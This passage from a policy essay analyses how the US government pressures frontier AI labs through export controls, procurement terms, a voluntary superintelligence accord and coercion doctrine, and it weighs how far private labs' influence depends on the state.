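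The same executive order was in force for both launches, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The apparent chance of punishment, *p* in the formula above, had changed. This is fairly good evidence that companies act in expectation of an override, but it doesn't show that they cooperate only for that reason. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the government's AI institute test their models in August 2024, before anyone had used export controls in this way. Even then, an executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests.

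Procurement gives the government influence as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order binds agencies, and a developer can ignore it by not selling to them. But one that wants federal customers has to either maintain a separate version for them or change the model for everyone. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, was also considering terms on how models handle government data. Such terms could affect a model's safeguards and hosting even if no law required private users to accept them.

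The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has even less legal force. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed on a single page to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and sees that the company fixes what they find.

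The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and had repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. That should make *p* small, but other possible penalties made it larger. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating several leading AI companies, and a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was considering whether existing liability law could be used against them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

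Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the most public action since then, by giving outside evaluators more access. But both had promised to do this before they signed the Accord, so by Dahl's test the Accord probably had little influence on those steps. Its influence would be easier to see at a company that had made no such promise.

On 3 December officials met all six signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. The Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced on 4 October, was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI 120 days later,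 on 1 February. The companies would therefore finish these steps just before the report. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the companies wanted to give officials less reason to recommend new rules.

The plastics case suggests that it will be harder to get companies to carry out the Accord than to sign it. Dates make it easier to notice when a company hasn't hired an auditor, but not to judge whether an auditor is any good.

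### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can influence a lab without making a rule. They can persuade it by giving reasons and letting it decide, offer or withhold the government's business, or coerce it by threatening to use public power against it unless it does what they want. American constitutional law leaves officials wide freedom to persuade and a good deal of freedom to choose what they buy, but it restricts their use of coercion against speech.

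The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies. He was legally free to ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly disregard a thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

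The Court applied the principle again in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. In a private meeting, she allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they cut their ties with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that the allegations, if true, showed a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must show that an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned consequences. Even then, a remedy can be hard to get. An appeals court later ruled that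 Vullo was immune from damages.

By these tests, the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is a borderline case. The government had just shown what it could do to a lab that refused, and the official's power over the recipient was obvious. But nobody has reported an explicit threat. Courts also have not settled how far a decision about who may use a model counts as speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Lin had an easier question because she found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Washington court, ruling on the other designation, rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

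The constitutional limit also depends on someone being willing to sue. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued rather than the distributor that had received the notices, and in *Vullo*, the gun group sued rather than the insurers. A company that regularly deals with a regulator has good reason to keep quiet, and so does an AI lab that needs export licences and government customers. Legion LegalTech, a customer, brought the case over Fable. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but only after the Pentagon had cut it off.

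### Why governments hold back

One reply is that the state also depends on the labs. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect a government's control to weaken as technology becomes more complex, because the government has to rely on the expertise of those it is supposed to control. Officials who settled the Fable dispute asked Anthropic for early access to its models, staff and computing power. They would not have needed these if they could have built and tested such models equally well themselves.

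Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, recall Charles Lindblom's argument that governments need private companies to invest if they want growth and jobs, and so respect business interests even when no one lobbies them. An administration that wants the United States to lead in AI has a similar reason to avoid damaging an American lab. Lindblom's argument explains why officials anticipate what companies might do, but it leaves out that companies also anticipate what officials might do.

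*Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) argues that companies have little incentive to cooperate with a weak government that cannot threaten them, and that such a government may avoid working with companies for fear of capture. Private rule-making would then be least effective where people need it most. But Börzel also considers substitutes for the state's threat, including market pressure and the fear of what would happen if nobody provided order. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of market pressure, although the company's expectations of the government may have mattered too.

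Courts offer less protection than they first appear to. Judge Lin's final ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's determination, when the 180 days for removing Claude had nearly run out, and the other designation remained in force. A lab with less money might have given in much sooner. The law gave more protection before any judge ruled, because the formal determination was much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced.

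National borders mainly limit what foreign governments can make an AI lab do. The European Commission met this limit when it wanted access to Mythos, but borders gave Anthropic no protection from the US government's order against Fable.

The most persuasive reply is that an override can be possible and still cost too much. Let *H* be the harm a refusal does to the government's aims, *s* the chance that an override succeeds and *K* its cost in lawsuits, delay and lost cooperation. Overriding is worthwhile when

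s × H > K

If *s* is 0.6 and *K* is $200 million, a lab can refuse any request worth less than about $333 million to the government. Within that range the lab decides, even though everyone agrees the state could compel it to comply. The range grows when courts are likely to intervene or when officials need the lab's help with something else. It shrinks if officials also want to make an example of the lab. Other suppliers were watching, which may be one reason the Pentagon did more than end a contract.

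### What is left of the argument

The US government has more control over whether an American lab releases or withdraws a model than over which uses the lab permits. It can stop a lab from offering a model and punish it for refusing a contract, but it has not shown that it can make a lab supply a model for a use the lab rejects. Taking Fable offline only required Anthropic to switch it off, which took less than five hours. Getting a Claude without the two restrictions required months of willing work from people who could resign, and officials never got it.

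The claim about expectation holds up best of the argument's premises, though as a matter of degree. Companies are most attentive to a threat that is recent, specific and easy to carry out, as OpenAI was in June. They have less to fear from a president who says he does not want to regulate. Börzel (2007) writes in *European Governance* that public and private actors "almost always" negotiate under a shadow of hierarchy. That seems right for frontier AI in the United States, but a threat can be present in nearly every negotiation without deciding the outcome.

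Private influence is better described as conditional on the state than as borrowed from it. The state can narrow that influence, but what it must give up to do so varies from one decision to another. If the influence were borrowed, the state could take it back on demand, but the Pentagon demanded control over two uses of Claude and obtained other companies' models instead. A successful order under the Defense Production Act forcing a lab to remove a restriction from its own model would be strong evidence that private influence is borrowed.
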